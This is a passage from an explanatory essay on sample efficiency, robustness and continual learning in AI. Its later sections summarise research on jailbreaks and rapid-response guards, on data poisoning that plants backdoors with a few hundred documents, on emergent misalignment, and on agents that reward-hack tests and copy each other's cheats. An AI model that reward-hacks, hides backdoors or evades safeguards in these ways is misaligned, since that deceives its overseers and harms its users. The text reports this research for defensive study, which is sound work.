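The textbook result belongs to the *probably approximately correct* framework, one of three mathematical theories of generalisation that Ilievski and colleagues describe. Suppose a learner considers |H| hypotheses and picks any one that fits all of its n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases will be no more than ε if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

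The proof is short. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has at most a (1 − ε)^n chance of fitting n random examples, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives the formula.

For a 95% chance of an error rate of 5% or less, ε and δ are both 0.05. A learner that considers all 2^100 sets in the number game then needs about 1,450 examples, and one whose prior leaves only 2^10 sets needs about 200. (Each example here is a number labelled as accepted or rejected. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer examples will often do.)

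The guarantee holds only if the truth is among the hypotheses and the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Distribution shift breaks the second condition. Suppose a driving program has learned a rule that is wrong only in fog, and 2% of its examples were foggy. On similar cases, its error rate is 2%, well within the limit. In a town with fog on half of all mornings, the same rule is wrong on half of all mornings, and the formula does not account for this increase.

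A small sample also contains fewer rare cases. Something that happens once in 1,000 cases has a 77% chance of appearing among 1,450 examples but only an 18% chance among 200. An efficient learner that stops at 200 will usually have to rely on its prior for such cases, so how well it handles them depends on whether the prior is right about them.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training examples, and on similar test cases, for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. For example, a network might identify cows by the grass they stand on and then miss a cow on a beach. A test won't reveal this if its photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs.

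In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known experiments on shortcuts in object recognition. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people named the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, did so only 22% of the time. Texture alone had been enough to sort most of the network's training photographs.

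The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. A network trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. It also performed better on several kinds of image distortion that were not in its training data. Both training sets had the same number of images, so the improvement came from the change in the images rather than from extra data.

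Larger models have since closed much of this gap without training on repainted photographs. In 2023, Google researchers reported that an image model with 22 billion weights, trained on about four billion images, chose the shape up to 87% of the time.

Shortcuts can also arise when a model learns from a few observations in its current input. ARC Prize's May 2026 analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 includes a game in which Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly interpreting a click as teleporting its character. The level could be finished despite this mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking targets to fill them and never recovered. The analysis lists solving a level without learning the game as a separate kind of failure.

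The models also failed because they repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. Opus tended to commit to a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept switching to others. These failures are no longer typical of the best systems on this test, since GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December with OpenAI's harness. But finishing one level is still weak evidence that a player has understood a game.

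### A human sense of similarity

If robustness depends on having the right prior, it might help to give machines a sense of similarity like people's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied this using questions of the form "is *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?" A model's *representational alignment* with people is the share of such questions on which it agrees with them. (This is different from aligning an AI system's values with ours.)

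Their theory imagines a teacher who can see a new object and describes it to a student only by answering such questions. If the student's sense of similarity reverses a fraction ε of the answers, each answer carries

1 + ε · log₂ ε + (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. A student in perfect agreement gets one full bit per answer. At 10% disagreement the figure is 0.53, so the student needs about twice as many answers, and at 40% it needs about 34 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that point they become informative again, because a student that nearly always disagrees can reverse everything it hears. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with few-shot learning best at high or low alignment and worst in between.

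Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people and found the U shape. They also found that highly aligned models did better on photographs that most image networks misclassify, and on sketches, paintings and toys of familiar objects. Both results held after they allowed for each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The theory may not explain the good results of models with low alignment. A model whose similarity judgements were unrelated to people's would agree with them about half the time, and the theory predicts the worst performance at that level of agreement. To benefit from low alignment, a model would have to reverse human judgements systematically, and it's hard to see why an image network would do that. The study is also correlational, and the models differ in design, so a design difference could produce both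 the alignment and the robustness.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the models. They first adjusted a large image model to predict which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. They then used it to generate a much larger set of human-like judgements, and fine-tuned other models on that set. The fine-tuned models agreed better with people, learned new categories better from a few examples and were more robust to distribution shift. This is better evidence that a human sense of similarity is a cause of robustness.

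However, the models had already trained on huge collections of images, so the experiment shows that human judgements can improve such training but not that they can replace it. The judgements also cover only still pictures of objects, which leaves out most of what a driver or a doctor has to know. The method matters too. Muttenthaler and other colleagues reported in 2023 that simply forcing a model's similarities between images to match people's could damage the finer distinctions it had learned and make it worse at other tasks.

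### Robustness from more data

Some of the largest gains in robustness came from using far more data. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million pictures with captions, over 300 times as many as ImageNet has. One version correctly labelled 76% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet. On photographs that fool most networks, CLIP scored 77% and the standard network 3%. On sketches, they scored 60% and 25%.

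In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues looked for the cause by training models that differed in one respect at a time. The variety of the training images accounted for most of the gain, while the captions and the number of images contributed little. A large and varied collection leaves fewer cases unfamiliar to the model, which improves robustness without making the model a more efficient learner.

Human priors can also hurt performance. The players who walked straight to the princess in Dubey and colleagues' game did worse than a program moving at random. A preference for classifying by shape, which helps with cats and elephants, would mislead someone sorting types of cloth. A prior helps under distribution shift if it captures something that stays the same when conditions change. People's priors are useful largely because objects keep their shapes and fall when dropped nearly everywhere people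 go.

### Estimating what has never happened

Robustness to a known change, such as photographs becoming sketches, is fairly easy to test. Reliability also depends on cases that nobody has thought of. There is a simple way to estimate how common these are, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the kinds of event that appear exactly once in a record:

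chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of events on record, and N₁ is the number of kinds seen only once. If a company has recorded 10,000 incidents, and 300 of them are of a kind that appears only once, then about 3% of the next incidents will be of a kind not in the record.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one incident from the record at random. The chance that none of the other 9,999 is like it is 300 in 10,000. Comparing the next incident with all 10,000 on record is almost the same, so the chance that it will be new is almost the same too.

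The method can also estimate how much sample efficiency improves reliability. A learner that handles every kind of incident correctly after seeing it once would still fail on the 3% of incidents that are of a new kind. A slower learner that needs two examples would also fail on kinds it has seen only once. These make up an estimated 2N₂/N of incidents, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 120, they add 2.4%, which brings the slower learner's failure rate to 5.4%. Faster learning prevents these repeated failures, but preventing first failures requires generalising to kinds the learner has never seen.

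Like the formula for hypotheses, the estimate assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the record. A new city or a software update can produce new kinds of incident at a much higher rate.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta went around such a bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

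Waymo explained this in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars slowed or stopped for school buses, but they also had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

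Waymo knew of 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, which is too rare to much affect an average safety score. A system that learns from fewer examples might not have avoided the problem, because the cars were already stopping for buses. The feature that made them drive on had been harmless until a change elsewhere in the software, which is one reason to test a changing system repeatedly.

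Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars. Later that month, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, mentioned 19 documented incidents in the city in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, and asked whether a fix existed. Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo and the district also collected data on bus lights in various conditions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

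The incidents continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes one from 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Their drivers had presumably learned the rule from a sentence or two in a handbook, so learning a rule quickly evidently doesn't guarantee following it.

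On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

The update didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and the period afterwards was much longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become rarer. Outsiders can't check this because the regulator has kept the total number confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same report quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. That is some evidence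 of improvement, but citations depend on somebody recording the incident, and Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many incidents go unnoticed in places where the buses have no cameras.

### A blind spot in Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself and is far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

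The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to escape. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the games. A human expert learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against one Go program.

Telling a novice how to defend against the trick is easy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether Go programs could learn to defend against it too. They examined three defences and trained a new attacker against each defended program. The figures below are for programs that searched about 65,000 positions per move.

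| Defence | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions written by hand | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-newer attackers | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

In the first two cases the program learned to beat the attacks it had practised against, but small changes in the size of the ring, or in the stones inside it, were enough to defeat it again. To a human player these differences are subtle and make the defence no harder. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason and lose a large area as a result. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo's play is still superhuman.

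The third defence replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. The usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a rule for judging small groups that fails on large rings. The vision transformer can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

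The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

Go is the clearest case in which learning from few examples and robustness go together. A person who understands why the ring is in danger can defend rings of any size, while KataGo saw many examples and learned to recognise those particular rings. Having the right concept makes the person robust and also lets her learn from few examples.

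### Can broad training cover enough cases?

Developers can accept that their models learn inefficiently and try to include nearly every case in training. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) described this approach as the companies' bet on office work. Most of what an accountant or analyst does is common, so a company can collect examples of it and train on them. The companies' revenue suggests that this approach is worth a great deal, even if the models never learn as efficiently as people.

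The CLIP results and the fall in texture bias as models grew both support this strategy. It also lets every copy of a model benefit from a case that only one has met. A human driver may see a particular hazard once in a lifetime, while a company with thousands of cars can collect many examples of it in a year.

The strategy's limits depend on how many kinds of rare case there are. Suppose the most common kind of incident is four times as frequent as the second, nine times as frequent as the third, and so on. The share of incidents that are of a kind not yet recorded then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number on record. To reduce that share from 3% to 0.3%, a company would need about a hundred times as many records, or a model that generalises better from those it has.

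Patel thought the answer would differ from job to job, because some jobs bring problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data. He counted software engineering among these and was willing to bet that demand for human engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Mistakes are also more serious in some jobs than in others. A 3% rate of unfamiliar cases may be acceptable for an assistant whose drafts somebody checks, but not for a driverless car.

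Opponents make the problem harder because someone looking for a weakness doesn't choose cases at random. The ring attack almost never arises in ordinary play, so KataGo would appear nearly perfect in a test on ordinary games, but an opponent who knows the attack will usually try it.

A company can also keep its system away from cases it can't yet handle. In 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls for unusual road conditions. One covered cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The other covered cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo had not finished a fix for the construction-zone fault when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, so the company restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

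## Can a few examples correct an AI system, or corrupt it?

A learner that draws broad conclusions from little evidence does so whether the evidence is good or bad. In the number game, for example, a Bayesian learner that has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 is nearly certain that the program accepts only the powers of two. Suppose someone now deliberately adds a false example, 50. Since 50 isn't a power of two, the learner drops that rule and probably settles on the even numbers instead, which changes its answer for 44 numbers.

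The learner can protect itself by allowing for errors. Suppose it initially gives the two rules equal odds and assumes that 1% of examples are random numbers. After seeing the false example 50, it still favours the powers of two by about 24 to 1. A second false example, such as 38, tips the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of the even numbers. But the same caution slows honest correction. If the program really does accept all even numbers, the learner now needs two surprising examples instead of one. Developers face this trade-off whenever they use a few examples to teach a model what people want or which requests to block.

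### Learning preferences from fewer comparisons

Developers teach language models what people prefer largely through comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to give each answer a score, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

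p = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Many comparisons teach the reward model almost nothing. If a user asks whether a comment is positive or negative, it matters little whether people prefer "Positive." or "Positive sentiment." A choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is more informative. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find informative pairs automatically. Its reward model has 100 slightly different scoring networks. The language model writes sixteen answers to each request, and each scoring network predicts which answer would be preferred in every possible pair. The system then requests feedback on the pair for which the predictions vary most.

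The spread of the predictions matters more than their average. If all 100 networks give the first answer a 50% chance, asking a person would do little to show which networks predict better. If half of them give it 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the person's choice will be evidence against one half or the other.

The system also updates both models after every 64 choices, so the next comparisons involve better answers. The older method collects all the choices before training. On a language model with 9 billion weights, the new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the older one achieved with 200,000. The frequent updates and the selection of pairs both contributed to this tenfold reduction.

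Asghari and colleagues also project that a model could learn as much from a million choices as the older method would from a billion. This is much less certain, because a billion is 5,000 times as many choices as they tried with the older method. A larger model trained on real human feedback, rather than people, made the choices and then judged the results. The experiment therefore shows how fast a model can learn the preferences of one simulated judge, but real people disagree with each other and sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer. Learning from fewer choices also gives each one more influence. If a model learns as much from 20,000 choices as it would have from 200,000, each choice has about ten times as much influence on average, including the careless and dishonest ones.

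### Learning values from a few judgements

Suppose a household robot takes a visitor's sweets and its owner objects. The owner would like the robot to conclude, without first trying it, that it shouldn't take money either. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied learners that predict ratings from similarity. When the learner has a rating for only one action, their formula reduces to

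predicted rating of the new action = similarity × rating of the old action

Suppose someone rates taking sweets −2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and a learner gives taking sweets and taking money a similarity of 0.9. The learner predicts −1.8 for taking money. A learner that compared actions by the length of their descriptions might use a similarity of 0.1 and predict only −0.2. Mistaken ratings spread the same way, so if someone rated taking sweets +2, the first learner would predict +1.8 for taking money.

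For the main experiment, the researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Twenty people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and other people judged how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then practised on 25 of the actions, repeatedly choosing from short lists and receiving a rating each time. The researchers tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

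During the test, the program chose an action rated below 50 about 18 times in 1,000 when it used human similarity judgements, compared with 438 times when it used similarity based on the length of the description. The human judgements also made the practice stage safer, with 38 bad choices instead of 594. When the researchers took the similarities from 20 language models instead, the models that agreed more with people generally led to better choices on new actions. The same was true for honesty, fairness and most of the other qualities they tried. The exception was the difficulty of an action, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard.

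Description length is an easy method to beat, and the program needed more feedback than the small number of actions suggests, receiving 1,000 ratings for 25 actions, or about 40 for each. The effect was also much weaker when chat models chose the actions. The correlation between human-like similarity and average rating was only 0.1, probably because most of the chat models hardly ever chose a bad action. So a human sense of similarity helps a system learn values from a few cases, but chat models may already have acquired much of it from their training.

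### Cases that the judgements leave open

Two people could agree about all 50 actions and disagree about the next one. Any set of observations also fits many theories, but events can expose a factual mistake, as when a bridge collapses after an engineer predicted it would hold. No experiment can show that a system has drawn the wrong conclusion about what people ought to want.

A system can also drop a concept it doesn't need for prediction. It might predict a crowd's movements from physics alone, without any concept of a person. But its goals still depend on that concept, which has to keep its meaning in situations nobody thought to describe. Some alignment researchers conclude that more examples won't be enough, and that developers need to build in an explicit ability to extend values to new cases as people do. This ability, *value generalisation*, consists of noticing that a case is unfamiliar,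 working out which concepts matter in it, and weighing them.

It is hard to work out which concepts matter because the way a case is described can determine how it is judged. In an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man. Anyone who sees the chicken can see that it isn't a man, but a system that receives only the words "featherless biped" has to suspect that the description leaves out something important.

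Larger models and more varied examples may be enough after all, since language models already discuss moral concepts well and the chat models in Wynn and colleagues' study made few bad choices. But a model can accurately predict what people would want without having that as its goal. And if people correct a model only after each failure, it may do harm in the next unfamiliar case before anyone can correct it.

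Another reply is that examples contain more information than the usual methods extract. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that these methods represent a person's values as one number for each outcome and so discard the relations between values. Suppose a woman turns down a better-paid job in another city. A single number records only that she preferred to stay. A system that learns she stayed to look after her father can predict that she might accept the same job if she could do it from home.

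Expecting one right answer in every new case is also unrealistic, since people disagree too. A more reasonable standard is for a system to do about as well as a sensible person, which includes asking when it is unsure. The argument for explicit value generalisation does show that examples can't settle every case without a suitable prior, but a prior learned from human writing could still be suitable. Better generalisation would probably also make an AI system more capable overall, which is why some supporters want to develop it while systems are still relatively weak.

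### Blocking a kind of misuse after one example

*Safety training* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording a request so that the model complies despite this training. Since no defence stops every jailbreak, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how quickly a developer could block a new kind after seeing it succeed once.

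In their best method, a language model writes 1,000 variations on the one known example. The developer then fine-tunes a *guard* on these variations and on ordinary harmless requests. The guard is a separate model that checks each request before the main model answers it. With one example of each of six kinds of attack, the guard reduced the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of modified attacks by 93.6%. It blocked few additional harmless requests.

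The guard learned so much from one example because of the variations. Without them, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with all 1,000 variations. The language model that writes the variations supplies a prior about which features of an attack can change without making it a different kind of attack.

Responding quickly helps only if somebody notices the attack and the first successful attempts do little damage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm. They also warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks to exploit it.

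Companies now use similar methods in products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor has been updating this way since April 2026. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. The company's staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which the system generates about 4,000 for training. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and requires about two hours of human work, down from 40 to 90. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without anyone having to take over.

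A guard that never changes can do badly against new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a leading guard stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind it wasn't trained on. The paper's adaptive guard recognised 96% of unfamiliar attacks as unfamiliar, and typically needed two updates to stop all attacks of a new kind.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker can exploit the same ability to learn from a few examples. *Data poisoning* means planting harmful material in a model's training data. It can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. That would make large models safer, because planting even 0.1% of a huge collection of text is impractical.

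In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success hardly depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

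A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each document, which roughly offsets the larger amount of clean text they train on for each planted one. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Using a hundred times as much clean data made little difference to the number of bad examples the attack needed.

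These results don't show that an outsider could plant a dangerous backdoor in a leading commercial model. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another simple backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive realistic safety training. The planted text also has to get through developers' web-page filters, a step that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines. Still, developers can't rely on the size of their data to protect them.

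### Narrow training with broad effects

Training examples can also cause unintended damage. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on several thousand examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should rule over people, even in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

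The broader misbehaviour largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the assistant's code was the same. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause it. One explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such answers. An assistant that secretly writes unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too, but one that writes it to help a teacher probably isn't. If so, the model is generalising sensibly from the examples, but in a way that developers don't want.

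Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical and financial advice, and in much smaller models. Researchers at OpenAI linked it to patterns of activity inside the network associated with disreputable characters. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it, so a model corrupted by a narrow set of examples may be fairly easy to correct.

The misbehaviour varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. Fine-tuning also shifted this activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, which helps explain why the misbehaviour spreads. Changing the learning schedule didn't reliably improve behaviour elsewhere without making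 the model worse at the narrow task.

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about learning from a few examples than the poisoning results, because the original experiment used thousands of examples and the models still answered most questions normally. It is also a separate effect from the one where fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

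A bad example can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in AI *agents*, systems that use tools and act with little human direction. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered each design and its predictions in advance.

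Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat. In team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

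Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures below come from several of them, so small differences mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
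| A cheat with no label, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |

Seeing one accepted cheat was enough to make most agents of this kind cheat. The other OpenAI models in the study also cheated more after seeing one, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A teammate's cheat might lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that cheating is permitted, by showing them how to pass, or both. Permission seems to matter, since agents copied identical code much more often when it was labeled as accepted by the system. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. But many agents also copied cheats labeled as rejected, which suggests that seeing a working method matters too.

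Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Only the planted cheater's position was random, so these two figures measure a neighbour's influence less cleanly than the experiments with labels do. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

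Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat on new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Harmful material in persistent memory could still outlast the conversation. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it isn't clear how often such chains start in ordinary use.

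### Defences that keep the benefit

The easiest protection is to check an example before a system learns from it. This lowers the share of false examples, so the learner doesn't have to become more cautious about every example. Sangfor's staff, for instance, confirm a threat before training begins. For teams of agents, Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents arrive before acceptance. Timing matters because the same warning left 82% of agents cheating when the system had already accepted the cheat, but only 20% when the cheat had no label. Rejecting a cheat while leaving it in view gave much weaker protection. Deleting it from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

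Developers can also add examples that show when a lesson doesn't apply. When Sangfor's guard learns to block requests for help with illegal gambling, half of its new training examples are harmless requests about gambling, such as requests for advice on how to avoid it. Ming and colleagues use these near misses to teach the guard to recognise the harmful purpose instead of blocking the whole topic, which unrelated harmless requests would not do.

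An explanation can also limit how broadly a model generalises from examples, as it did when Betley and colleagues' examples mentioned a security class. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat in training also misbehaved more widely. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, but not the cheating itself. In Vaid's experiments, explanations in the current input had mixed results. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna.

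Putting quick corrections into a guard separate from the main model limits the damage a bad correction can do. The guard may block the wrong requests or let harmful ones through, but the main model's weights stay the same, and the developer can go back to an earlier version of the guard. The guard still needs protection, since an attacker who slips false examples into its training might teach it to ignore a real threat.

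Finding the damage afterwards is harder. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested detection methods on about 800 models with backdoors. One method tried many candidate strings and ranked them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but three more elaborate methods never did. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran another scanner on models poisoned in various ways. The scanner found the triggers in two models and missed them in two others. It found nothing in 18 more models, because their poisoning affected a whole type of task and had no trigger.

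Checking examples before the system learns from them therefore looks like the best way to reduce the danger while keeping fast learning, at least where somebody can tell good examples from bad ones. Hidden tests can check code, and security staff can check for known kinds of attack. Preferences and values have no such test, so the closest substitute is to ask several people about the same case, and to ask more people when one judgement would change the system's behaviour in many other cases. This requires more data than efficient methods otherwise need, but only for the judgements with the widest effects.

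## How can an AI system keep learning after it is deployed?

Most research on continual learning has focused on changing a system's weights, while most products store text instead. Weights are harder to update than text because a network uses the same weights for nearly everything it does.

### How new training erases old abilities

Suppose a tiny network has only two weights, *u* and *v*. Its error on task A is

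10(u − 1)² + 0.1(v − 1)²

which is lowest when both weights are 1. The task depends on *u* a hundred times as much as on *v*. The error on task B is (u + v − 4)², which is zero for any two weights that add up to 4.

After the network learns task A, its weights are (1, 1) and its error on task B is 4. Training on task B raises both weights equally, to (2, 2), because B depends on both in the same way. The error on B falls to zero, but the error on A rises from zero to 10.1. Training on B did not measure the error on A, so it did nothing to prevent this increase. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers first described it in 1989.

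The network didn't have to forget. At (1, 3), its error on B would also be zero, and its error on A would be only 0.4. Large networks have far more weights than this one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that large networks therefore probably have a solution to the new task close to their solution to the old one, but finding it is difficult.

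Ordinary training avoids the problem by shuffling examples of every task together. A deployed system can't shuffle in examples it hasn't seen yet. For example, it may handle one customer's accounts in March and another's in April.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones, and each test covered only the pair the network had just learned, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower the score. Early on, the networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a much simpler linear network, and sometimes worse.

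The same thing happened to a simulated ant that learned to walk by trial and error. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed on every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to input. Training can't adjust a unit whose output is always zero, so the unit tends to stay dormant.

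Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to new random values at each step. They conclude that networks need such randomness to keep learning. Their results only partly support this, because weight decay alone kept the image networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But with the ant, weight decay made the weights so small that the ant never settled on a good way of walking, and adding the random resets worked better.

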